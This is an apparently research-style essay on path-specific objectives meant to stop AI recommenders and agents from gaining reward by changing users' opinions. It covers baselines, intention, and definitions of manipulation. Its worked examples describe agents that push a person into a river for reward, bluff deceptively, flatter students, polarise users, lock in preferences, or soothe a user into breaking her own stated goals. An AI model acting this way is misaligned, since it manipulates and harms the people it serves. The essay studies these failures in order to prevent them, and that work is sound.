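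Oberst and Sontag prefer programs that satisfy counterfactual stability. This condition excludes the switch from state 2 to state 3 here, because the second action makes state 3 less likely and leaves the chance of state 2 unchanged. The condition is a plausible assumption, but it cannot be tested with data.

Simulators usually draw separate random numbers for separate variables, which amounts to assuming that the noise terms are independent. Andrews and Didelez give a medical example in which this assumption would be wrong. A gene slows people's walking if they don't have knee surgery. If they do, it causes scarring, which lowers their quality of life. The same people are prone to both effects, but nobody shows both, because each person either has the surgery or doesn't. A simulator that ignored the gene could match the results of every experiment on surgery, walking speed and quality of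 life, and still give the wrong direct effect.

Andrews and Didelez also give bounds that don't require the assumption. We can apply them to the earlier example of two items, where the operator approved of winning clicks through article quality but not through hardened taste. Under the default, 80% of users have unhardened tastes, and 38% of all users would click on item a if their tastes were unhardened. Between 18% and 38% of users must therefore belong to both groups. For hardened tastes the figures are 20% and 78%, so the overlap is between 0% and 20%. Adding the two ranges puts item a's path-specific score between 0.18 and 0.58. The same calculation for item b gives a range of 0.34 to 0.67. Assuming independence gives single scores of 0.46 for item a and 0.55 for item b, which puts item b ahead. But the ranges overlap, so we cannot tell from these click rates alone which item has the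 higher score.

Over many steps such ranges tend to widen. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, study how far counterfactuals in decision processes can vary when the designer knows neither the exact transition probabilities nor the causal model behind them. In principle, one has to consider every possible table that assigns a next state to each combination of state and action. With ten states and four actions there are 10⁴⁰ such tables. Their formulas avoid this search and give bounds that hold for every causal model meeting their conditions and every set of probabilities within ranges estimated from data. These conditions are counterfactual stability and a related condition. Without them, the bounds often run from 0 to 1.

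Their method analyzes a run that has already happened, for example to find which doses a doctor should have changed to save a patient, so a designer could not use the formulas directly to train an agent. But they look for the fewest changes that would have worked even in the worst case, and a designer could also judge options by their worst case. By that standard, item b is the better choice, at 0.34 against 0.18.

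Farquhar and colleagues' practical methods draw the delicate state from a forecast distribution. If the program draws it with fresh random numbers, the imputed opinions are those of a random user who started in the same state, rather than those the simulated user would have had. This substitution is close to the recanting twin that statisticians use, and it can change the score in the same ways.

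Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates will sometimes be inaccurate, but note that all of them remove the incentive because none contains a path from the action to the delicate state. A bad simulator can therefore make the agent choose posts suited to people unlike its real users without giving it a reason to change those users. This holds only if the simulator correctly represents which variables affect which others.

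### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path, beside a river, and the agent can push them into the water. The delicate state is the person's position.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
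| Short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a return of 10. Here a designer could easily prevent barging by subtracting 11 for it. Farquhar and colleagues call the return with this penalty the oracle return. They use it to evaluate the agents but not to train them, since the method is meant for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

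The path-specific agent's reward is calculated as if the person stays in their present position at every later step, whatever the agent does. If the person is on the short path, barging doesn't clear it in this calculation, so the short path earns no reward and the agent takes the long one.

They also tested an agent that has a 0.1 chance of acting at random at each step.

| Agent | Behaviour | Actual return | Path-specific return | Oracle return |
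|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | – | −1 |
| Path-specific, no random actions | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 0.1 random | Takes the long path, adapts after accidents | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the agent accidentally pushes the person into the river. At the next step, it reads the person's new position and imputes that instead of the original one. The short path is now worth 10, so the agent takes it. If it had kept imputing the original position, it would have taken the long path to avoid someone who was no longer there.

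The figures fit an agent that barges by accident 5% of the time and afterwards takes the short path 95% of the time. Its expected return is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1), or about 1.43. The penalty averages 0.05 × 11 = 0.55, which leaves about 0.9. By the same arithmetic, an agent with the same accidents that still preferred the long path would have an oracle return of about 0.5. The random agent earns more actual reward than the careful one only because it sometimes pushes someone into a river.

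With these payoffs, if delay doesn't reduce the return, barging first and then taking the long path also has a path-specific return of 1, because the calculation still puts the person on the path after the barge and the long path is still open. An agent that broke the tie by barging would then find the person in the river and collect 10. A small discount on later rewards makes taking the long path immediately strictly better, but then the discount is what prevents the barge, since the objective otherwise gives the agent no reason either to push the person in or to avoid doing so.

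Sahbane and colleagues encountered a more extreme tie. They trained agents on two small games in which one player can mislead another. In one, the first player is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise, and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees only that choice and attacks players who retreat. The first player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. A weak player therefore does best by bluffing that it is strong. When Sahbane and colleagues cut the arrow from the first player's choice to the opponent's, only the 1 point still depended on the first player's choice, and that player learned to be honest.

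In the other game, a player reports which of three numbers came up and earns points only through the bet that a second player makes. With the arrow cut, every report had the same value to the agent, so it learned nothing, although honest reports would have helped both players. Another method, which checked each policy for deception before accepting it, learned the honest policy in both games.

### Whether the agent intends its influence

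Farquhar and colleagues say that their method can be seen as producing an agent that does not intend to affect the delicate state. They take the idea of intention from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, an agent intends to affect a variable if it would have no reason to prefer its action were that variable guaranteed to turn out the same way whatever the agent did. The full definition allows several variables to supply the reason together, and requires the smallest such set. The ordinary agent in the river example intends to affect the person's position, because if the person were going to end up in the river anyway, the agent could skip the barge and still get 10.

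*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this into a definition of intending a particular outcome in particular circumstances. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intending to bring about an outcome, and under their definition an agent intends the best outcome it considers possible. Suppose a recommender's users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which counts as viewing. If sleeping viewers bring the most reward, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the recommender intends people to watch only when they are asleep, an outcome it cannot influence. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes, according to its own model of the world.

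They prove that a diagram with one decision allows this kind of intention over a variable exactly when a path runs from the decision through the variable to utility, which is also the criterion for an instrumental control incentive. An agent that maximises reward in G′ and also models the world as G′ therefore cannot intend any change in the delicate state.

This covers only what lawyers call direct intent. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would start the fire even if the car were doomed anyway. But the law also recognises indirect intent, which includes side effects that are almost certain. Someone who blows up a plane to claim the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers. Similarly, a recommender trained on the path-specific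 objective would not directly intend to polarise users, but it would indirectly intend to if it could foresee that its posts would have that effect.

The result also depends on which variables the designer includes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that somebody diverts onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. The person who diverted the trolley intended the hit but not the death if the model has separate variables for them, but intended the death if the model treats them as a single event.

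The river example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a designer adds a robust variable for whether the path is clear, and draws separate arrows from barging to the clear path and from barging to the person's position. Cutting the second arrow leaves the first, so the agent still gets credit for clearing the path, and it barges. Under its model, it intends only to clear the path. In a correct graph, barging clears the path by moving the person, so cutting the arrow to their position removes the credit.

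Ward and colleagues also propose inferring intention from behaviour by guaranteeing an outcome that the agent's policy brings about and observing whether the agent would then choose a different policy. They prove that this test agrees with the definition based on the agent's own model if the agent maximises its utility under every such change and if it departs from an alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility.

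To apply this test to the path-specific agent, the observer should guarantee the outcome that the agent's own policy produces, which is that the person stays on the path. The agent then doesn't change its behaviour. If the observer instead puts the person in the river at the start, the agent switches from the long path to the short one, but this isn't evidence that it meant to push them in, because its own policy doesn't lead to that outcome.

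Even the right behavioural test can wrongly imply that a path-specific agent intended to polarise users. Suppose both political and apolitical posts polarise users, who stay mild only under the default of showing nothing. The path-specific agent scores posts for mild users, so it chooses apolitical posts, which they click 4 times in 10, over political ones, which they click 3 times in 10. Now suppose users are guaranteed to become polarised, even under the default. After retraining, the agent scores posts for polarised users and switches to political posts, which they click 6 times in 10, compared with 2 in 10 for apolitical ones. The behavioural definition takes this switch to mean that the agent had intended to polarise users. But the agent switched because it was scoring posts for different users, and polarisation had reduced its actual click rate from 4 in 10 to 2 in 10. The equivalence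 proof doesn't apply because a path-specific agent does not maximise actual clicks.

A trained agent may also have learned a goal its designer never gave it. Ward and colleagues discuss agents trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one of these agents, the agent ignored it and carried on to the end. Agents trained with coins in many places did go for the coin.

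Something similar could happen with the path-specific objective. If real and imputed opinions hardly differ during training, an agent that has learned to maximise actual clicks will score about as well as one that has learned the intended objective. A designer can tell the two agents apart only by testing them where the objectives favour different posts, for example on simulated users who would click more after being polarised.

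## Deciding which influence on people is legitimate

A path-specific objective excludes an influence only if someone has marked its path as blocked, and the mathematics works whichever paths are marked. If the recommender's designer approved the arrow from posts to opinions and blocked the one from posts to clicks, the same formulas would train an agent to get clicks only by changing users' opinions.

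### What a label can express

Each label applies to an arrow between two variables, whatever values those variables take. Blocking the arrow from posts to opinions therefore removes credit for posts that correct a rumour as well as posts that spread one, and approving it credits both. Labels can separate two kinds of influence only if the graph has a different path for each.

A label also can't favour some values of a variable over others. If a user's opinions can become "well informed" or "polarised", the designer can't approve changes towards one and block changes towards the other. The designer could add a reward for being well informed, but would then have to decide which opinions qualify, which the method was meant to avoid.

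But labels can depend on facts that the agent's present action doesn't affect. A designer could use one graph for users who have signed up for a maths course and another for everyone else, so that changing someone's beliefs about maths counts as legitimate only for the first group.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how a designer can tell which aspects of a person an agent may influence, and they regard the answer as a value judgement hidden inside a technical choice. The judgement is needed even for users' loyalty, which Farquhar and colleagues treat as robust, because a site can win loyalty through good service or by making users anxious about what they will miss when they log off. An agent that is allowed to pursue reward through loyalty is rewarded for both.

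### Which accounts of manipulation fit a graph

Ideally, the designer would block manipulation and allow honest persuasion, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe the possible definitions of manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

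A causal graph represents incentives as paths from the agent's action through the person to the reward. But an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent with an incentive to manipulate may never discover how, and a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating internet text, even if they bring it no reward. Blocking a path in the objective does not prevent a model from learning such habits from its training data.

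Intent can also be represented in a graph, but the graph has to show the agent's own model of the world, which is hard to extract from a neural network. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent is too broad, since it would include an agent that took a manipulative action once while exploring at random. If manipulation has to be intentional, an agent that has actually learned a path-specific objective does not manipulate people's opinions, however much it changes them.

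Harm is harder to represent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss one definition, under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. A causal model can supply what would have happened without the action, but somebody still has to judge which outcome is better. For example, many more people become organ donors when they have to opt out than when they have to opt in, because few bother to change the default. Some would call an opt-out default a beneficial manipulation, while others would say it harms people by bypassing their deliberation.

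Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't accept it has been coerced. But people can seemingly be manipulated even when they know about the influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists continual nagging and threats to sulk as manipulative tactics, and the target of these usually knows what is going on. Ashton and Franklin, in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), also hold that people can be manipulated while knowing how it works.

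Adding a variable for the user's awareness to the graph wouldn't let a designer block an arrow only when the user is unaware, because a label applies to an arrow whatever the value of that variable. The designer would also have to decide what the user must be aware of. People may know that a program picks the posts they see but not that its operator trained it on clicks. Asking people whether the system changed them is unreliable, since they may be mistaken and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

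Two participants in a forum discussion of path-specific objectives disagreed about whether covert influence is a coherent idea. One argued that a recommender couldn't be trained to avoid it, because any post will appeal to somebody's biases or emotions, so any classification would be subjective or rest on arbitrary social norms. The other replied that recommenders don't have to aim at covert means for this to be a worry, since such means may be the easiest way to get reward and nobody trains recommenders to avoid them. The sceptic doubted that there was a real difference between using covert means and not using them. The defender's account would explain why covert influence arises, if the category makes sense, but a designer who wants to block it still needs a definition. The defender suggested influence that bypasses rational deliberation.

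### Bypassing deliberation

This account suits a causal graph best because it concerns the route an influence takes. The designer draws one path from posts through deliberation to opinions and another directly from posts to opinions, then approves the first and blocks the second. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly distinguishes manipulation, which compromises a person's reasoning, from rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny.

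However, manipulators often use people's reasoning. A politician who quotes scripture he doesn't believe in gives religious voters an apparent reason to support him, and relies on them to draw the conclusion. Other influences bypass deliberation but aren't clearly manipulative. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may tell people nothing new.

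The recanting witness problem can also arise in the graph. Suppose a news report frightens a reader. The fear makes them look into the danger more carefully but also accept some claims without checking. Fear then lies on both the path through careful thinking and the path through unchecked acceptance, so experiments can't isolate the effect of the careful thinking.

The sceptic in the forum discussion proposed a definition based on Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of a system from the rest, so that once we know their values, learning about the outside gives us no more information about the inside. A bacterium's membrane is roughly a Markov blanket. The bacterium lets some things in through channels it controls, and the sceptic compared manipulation to something that pierces the membrane. The proposal builds on Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a*,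 which defines the boundary of a living system as an approximate Markov blanket with a direction of influence.

Under this proposal, a path-specific objective would approve paths that pass through a person's membrane and block any that bypass it. The defender of covert influence objected that all information alters the brain, and that covert and open messages enter through the same eyes and ears. If the membrane consists only of the senses, every post passes through it and the objective blocks nothing. If it also includes critical thinking, the proposal is the same as the deliberation account.

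*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests that an AI system could find the blankets by causal discovery, which means inferring a causal graph from data. The researcher Abram Demski doubts that blankets can follow moving things, according to a summary of his view in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*. If the variables describe small regions of space and time, a grasshopper that might jump either way will not stay inside any fixed set of them. A recommender's designer could avoid this by using variables that describe the user instead of regions of space, but would still have to decide what belongs in the membrane.

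The philosopher Klenk's account of manipulation, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, is harder for path-specific objectives to satisfy. He thinks influence is manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons to people doesn't explain the influencer's choice of method. This can include people who share fake news to show which group they belong to, even if they don't care whether anyone believes it. A path-specific recommender is indifferent to how its posts affect users' opinions, but its influence can still be manipulative by Klenk's standard. To meet that standard, the designer would have to give the agent an incentive to inform people as well as remove its incentive to change them.

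### Teaching and flattery

Suppose a student rates an online tutor out of 10 and gives an ordinary lesson a 5. A clear explanation raises the rating to 8, because the student now understands fractions. Flattery raises it to 9, because the student now believes they are gifted. The graph has a single variable for the student's beliefs, and the tutor affects the rating only through that variable.

If the designer approves the path through beliefs, the tutor learns to flatter. Blocking that path makes the explanation, the flattery and the ordinary lesson all score 5, so the tutor has no reason to teach. Carroll, Chan and colleagues similarly point out that systems that choose the order of maths exercises would be useless without an incentive to change what students believe.

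The designer could split the variable by kind of input, with one path for the tutor's information and another for its praise. If the designer approves information and blocks praise, the explanation scores 8 and the flattery scores 5. But an agent that can't gain from the blocked input has a reason to get the same result through the approved one. The tutor can flatter with information by mentioning only the exercises that the student got right. Similarly, in an example from Carroll, Chan and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real, recent crashes. Blocking praise can also block information, since "that's the right answer" is both.

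Splitting by mental process would mean separate variables for the student's understanding and mood. This would catch flattery that works by cheering the student up, but not the selective report, which works through understanding. The designer would also have to measure or simulate the two processes separately. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that even the boundary between a person's preferences and beliefs is hard to draw, and that an AI system may represent people in different terms. A designer would face the same difficulties in separating evidence from pressure in a conversational assistant.

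For fractions, a simpler solution is to reward the tutor for test results and approve the path through the student's beliefs. This works because beliefs about fractions, unlike political opinions, can be tested against right answers, and so aren't delicate.

### When the person who judges also changes

Whether a change is legitimate may also depend on which version of the person we ask. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which adds the person's cognitive state to the usual decision process. The cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what the AI does. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. Every possible version of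 the person can evaluate every step, including steps at which the person is in a different state.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His two selves score the actions like this:

| Who judges | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
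| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and scores each step by his preferences at that moment. Training a recommender on clicks is similar, since users click according to their preferences at the time. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, and each later one scores 100. Over two steps, showing conspiracy theories scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so influencing Bob scores higher from the third step onwards. Natural Bob would give the three conspiracy theories a total of −300.

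Carroll, Foote and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function that the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because his natural self wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while his influenced self wants it always to show them.

Most people would side with natural Bob. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores nudges at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energetic, and energetic Diana scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Here many people would side with energetic Diana, the self the AI produced, although the trainer may be overriding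 Diana's right not to be bothered.

If the default is inaction, a path-specific objective that blocks the path through the cognitive state keeps Bob from becoming a conspiracy theorist, but it also means Diana doesn't start exercising. Approving the path allows both changes. The two cases have identical graphs and equations, so a rule based only on those can't treat them differently.

One objection is that the model omits relevant facts. Perhaps Diana installed the trainer to get fit, and Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice. Adding Diana's request would make the two models different. But someone would still have to decide that the request matters more than her present wish to be left alone, which is the same kind of decision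 as labelling a path.

Another reply is that natural Bob's objection should count for more when more steps are affected. If his −100 became more negative as the number of steps increased, the agent would never gain by influencing him. But influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop escalating.

Some cases are clear. In another example from the paper, a person's original and influenced selves both prefer inaction. The original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. An agent that adds up the scores from each moment will still influence the person at every step but the last, because the influenced self scores both options higher. If the designer blocks the path through the person's cognitive state and uses inaction as the default, the agent does what both selves want.

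### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin think that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that a recommender has to learn what users think about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. People also care how a change comes about, and may welcome learning something for themselves but resent being steered.

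They propose that a recommender should forecast how an item would change the user's preferences and ask for consent before showing it, a little like the age ratings and warnings before a film. The system could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that someone whose history suggests a taste for 1970s musicals could say that it was a passing mood. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask people how much time they want to spend there next month, and ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed.

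A path-specific objective could use the answers to choose a different set of labels for each user. Bob's path would stay blocked, and Diana's would open if she had asked for nudges. This solves the problem of Bob and Diana, but it requires forecasting what each item will do to each person, and the agent could now gain by influencing what users ask for. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change what users want to want and then change their preferences with their full consent. They leave open how easy that would be. The designer could treat these attitudes as delicate state too, so that the agent gets no credit for obtaining consent, although it might still change them as a side effect.

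It also matters when we ask. In another example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, and she ends up eating junk food without guilt, truly satisfied. She would be horrified if we asked her beforehand, but she approves afterward. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that satisfying people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects their agency or has won their compliance by shaping what they want.

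If Alice gives two different answers, we need to know why. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow some changes in people's moral preferences, such as those that come from careful thought, and ignore others, and that telling them apart requires understanding the mechanism behind the change. So a designer who asks people for their views still needs a causal account of how they came to their answers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) emphasises that norms also change across whole societies, through generational change or sudden shifts in circumstances. A designer may therefore have to revise labels that once seemed right.

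Even reliable answers may not settle what a company should do. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that platforms have a direct conflict of interest with users who want to spend less time on them, and that it may be unethical to respect some of people's wishes about who they become.

### A veto for every possible self

Carroll, Foote and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require anyone to choose between selves. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

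EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable cognitive state θ

where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing and EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by the self in state θ. Each self that the person could become therefore has a veto over anything it considers worse than inaction. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. The scores of different selves don't have to be on the same scale, because the test never adds them up.

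The test allows some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would each prefer their own career, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so persuading Taylor either way passes. Teaching a student fractions could also pass if the student would prefer the lesson to no lesson, both with and without the knowledge. Flattery would fail if the student's unflattered self objected to it, but it might pass if the student enjoyed being flattered from the start.

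The rule is so strict that often only inaction passes. Natural Bob vetoes every conspiracy theory, and tired Diana vetoes every nudge. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared the rule with seven other objectives and found that each of the others can leave some self worse off than if the AI system had done nothing. They see strictness as their rule's main drawback, but add that if no action passes, the developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

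The more ways a system can change a person, the more possible versions of that person it has to satisfy, including some that nobody would want to consult. Suppose Bob asks for fact checks, and the system could turn him into a conspiracy theorist who hates them. That possible Bob can veto the fact checks, even if the system would never actually produce him. The test also requires comparing the system's policy with one of doing nothing, and it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean for a recommender, which has to show its users something.

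## Choosing the baseline for the counterfactual person

A path-specific objective has the same difficulty, because it scores each post for a user whose opinions developed as they would have under some default, and someone has to choose that default. The default, or baseline, determines which person the agent tries to please, even after the paths have been labeled to specify which influence earns the agent credit.

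### Three ways to fill in the missing preferences

Suppose the agent is at step t, with robust state sₜ and delicate state zₜ, and the designer needs a value z̄ to impute for the delicate state n steps later. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three options:

policy baseline: z̄ ~ P(Zₜ₊ₙ | sₜ, zₜ, following π₀)

state baseline: z̄ ~ p̂(Zₜ₊ₙ | sₜ, zₜ)

fixed baseline: z̄ = zₜ

The sign ~ means that the program draws z̄ at random from the distribution on the right.

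For the policy baseline, π₀ is a default policy that the designer trusts. The designer starts a simulation from the present state, lets π₀ choose an action, draws the next states, and repeats this n times. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled option, but it requires a model of the whole system, including how users respond to posts that the operator may rarely have shown them. It fails if the model is wrong or if the trusted policy influences users badly.

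The state baseline leaves out the policy and uses a rule, p̂, for how the delicate state tends to change by itself. The designer needs to know only how people's tastes usually change, perhaps from surveys of people who don't use the site. The site's own logs are a worse source because the recommender helped change its users' tastes, so a rule fitted to the logs would include the recommender's influence as if it were natural.

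The fixed baseline requires measuring only each user's present preferences, and it works when those preferences would have changed little without the agent's influence. For example, a recommender uses a fixed baseline if it is rewarded for the clicks it would get from users who kept their original opinions. This baseline is less suitable over long periods and for people who are changing quickly, such as teenagers.

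Farquhar and colleagues tried all three baselines in a simulated recommender and found that they reduced preference drift by similar amounts. Their default policy recommended topics at random. Their rule slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step, and their fixed baseline kept the preferences that users had at the start. The rule assumes that people's tastes narrow on their own, which a designer would have to check for real users.

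### When the choice of baseline matters

Sometimes any baseline will do. In the earlier example of two items, a hardened taste added 0.4 to the chance of a click on either item, and item b came out 0.09 ahead. If the baseline chance of a hardened taste were 0.7 instead of 0.2, both scores would rise by 0.2 and item b would still be 0.09 ahead. More generally, if the reward has the form

R = f(a) + g(z)

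then the score of action a is f(a) + E[g(z̄)], and the second term is the same for every action. The designer could get the baseline badly wrong without changing what the agent does. Over several steps, this also requires that users' preferences don't alter the effect of actions on the robust state, for example how much loyalty a good post wins.

But recommenders exist because people like different things, so their rewards will rarely add up in this way. Suppose the chance of a click depends on the item and the user like this:

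| Item | Political user | Cooking fan |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Cooking | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An item here could be a series of posts that runs for a month, with the reward depending on whether the user clicks on the last one. By then the user's interests may have changed. If q is the baseline chance that the user is political by the end of the month, the scores are

political item: 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q

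cooking item: 0.3q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.3q

Both items score 0.48 when q is 0.4. Below that the agent prefers the cooking item, and above it the political one. Now take someone who is a cooking fan today, in the month before an election. The values of q below are invented, but they show how much can depend on the designer's choice:

| Baseline | Chance of becoming political | Political item | Cooking item |
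|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences frozen today | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| No feed | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Random feed | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Yesterday's recommender, which showed political posts | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

All four baselines remove the agent's incentive to change the user's interests, but the agent sends recipes under two of them and politics under the other two. The political item's score minus the recipe's is always q − 0.4, so a small forecasting error near the threshold can change which item the agent sends while barely affecting the score. The effect on the user may still be large, because the two items can change the user's interests in very different ways and the score doesn't include those changes.

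### Frozen preferences and lock-in

Carroll, Foote and colleagues examine a similar choice in their model of people whose past and future selves can all judge an AI system. One of their objectives, the initial reward, scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start:

Σₜ R(θ₀, t)

Here R(θ, t) is the score that the person would give to step t if they were in cognitive state θ. This can lead to lock-in, in which a system unnaturally keeps a person in one cognitive state while they use it, even though it might seem to leave the system with no reason to change anyone. The term comes from writers who worry that advanced AI could stop a whole society's values from changing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues apply it to one person over a shorter time.

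In one example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot whose developers learnt his preferences at the start and trained it to satisfy them over many conversations. If Charlie began by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the chatbot with his later preferences may not help, because its encouragement may have kept them from changing.

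A system can also keep someone's preferences from changing by getting in their way. In a version of the video game *Overcooked*, a person and a robot make soup together. The person initially cares only about delivering plates and the team's score, but doing a task makes them enjoy it more. While crossing the kitchen, they notice that they could help the team by carrying an onion to the pot. A robot that evaluates outcomes by the person's initial preferences has a reason to block them, because if they come to like handling onions, they will spend less time delivering plates.

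A path-specific agent with a fixed baseline would not have this reason. The robot in the example scores events by the person's initial tastes, but it still predicts that the real person's tastes will change and affect their behavior. A path-specific objective replaces the person's tastes with the baseline ones throughout the calculation, so the simulated person can carry the onion and still prefer plates afterwards.

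The path-specific agent may still unintentionally keep people's preferences from changing. For example, a cooking fan's friends may be getting them interested in politics. With preferences frozen, the cooking item still scores 0.6 and the political one 0.2, so the agent keeps sending recipes, which could keep that person focused on cooking.

### Following the natural course of preferences

A designer can avoid freezing people by imputing preferences that change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call one such objective the natural shifts reward. It scores each step by the preferences the person might have had by then if the system had done nothing, weighted by their probabilities:

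Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) R(θ, t)

They count path-specific objectives among the earlier proposals that resemble it. With this objective, Charlie's chatbot would start questioning his unhealthy thoughts at about the time he would have questioned them himself.

A person's natural course may be bad. If someone would have developed a gambling habit without the system, the natural shifts reward scores posts by the preferences of the gambler they would have become, so betting tips score well. *Constructive Alignment* warns that a baseline of no intervention can help limit manipulation but isn't enough where people's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Using the natural shifts reward also means giving up on helping people change for the better in ways they wouldn't have managed alone. The system may even get more reward by influencing people away from their natural course,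 if their natural preferences favour the results.

The initial and natural shifts rewards change how the designer scores the system, but they don't limit its actual influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also consider a constrained version that does. The system maximises the scores that people give at each moment with the preferences they really have, but it may use only policies for which

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)

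The equation requires people's preferences to follow the same course, with the same probabilities, as they would if the system did nothing. This prevents lock-in as well as deliberate manipulation. But almost anything a system does will change someone's preferences slightly, and the equation forbids even slight changes. In all five of the paper's worked examples, including Bob's conspiracy theories and Diana's exercise, the best policy under this constraint is the one that counts as inaction.

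The constraint can also allow a lot of influence, because it applies only to probabilities. Suppose our cooking fan has a 0.3 chance of becoming political with no feed, a 0.9 chance after the political item and a 0.1 chance after the cooking item. Neither item alone satisfies the constraint. But an operator could show the political item to a random quarter of such users and the cooking item to the rest. The overall chance would then be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, as the constraint requires. Yet at least three in ten users would end up with different interests than they would have had with no feed.

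### Doing nothing on a site that people already use

In one of the five examples, a site can show either ordinary news or clickbait. Carroll, Foote and colleagues treat showing the news as inaction because, they argue, a site that ranks posts by users' votes would probably show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. More generally, they think a default can be useful for theory even when it is hard to define in practice, and that designers should be more cautious about influence where the default is especially hard to define.

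Researchers who study how algorithms amplify content also need a neutral comparison, and haven't agreed on one. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, the most common choice is a feed in reverse chronological order. Other researchers compare a recommender with another recommender, with random recommendations or with no platform. None of these is fully neutral. A chronological feed, for example, favours whoever posts most often.

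In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) define natural preference shifts as the changes that would occur if users had full control over how their preferences developed and could see and take in all the available content. Nobody has data on such users, so they use random recommendations as a substitute. Random recommendations at least take the choice of posts away from the recommender, which might otherwise give users a false idea of what content exists.

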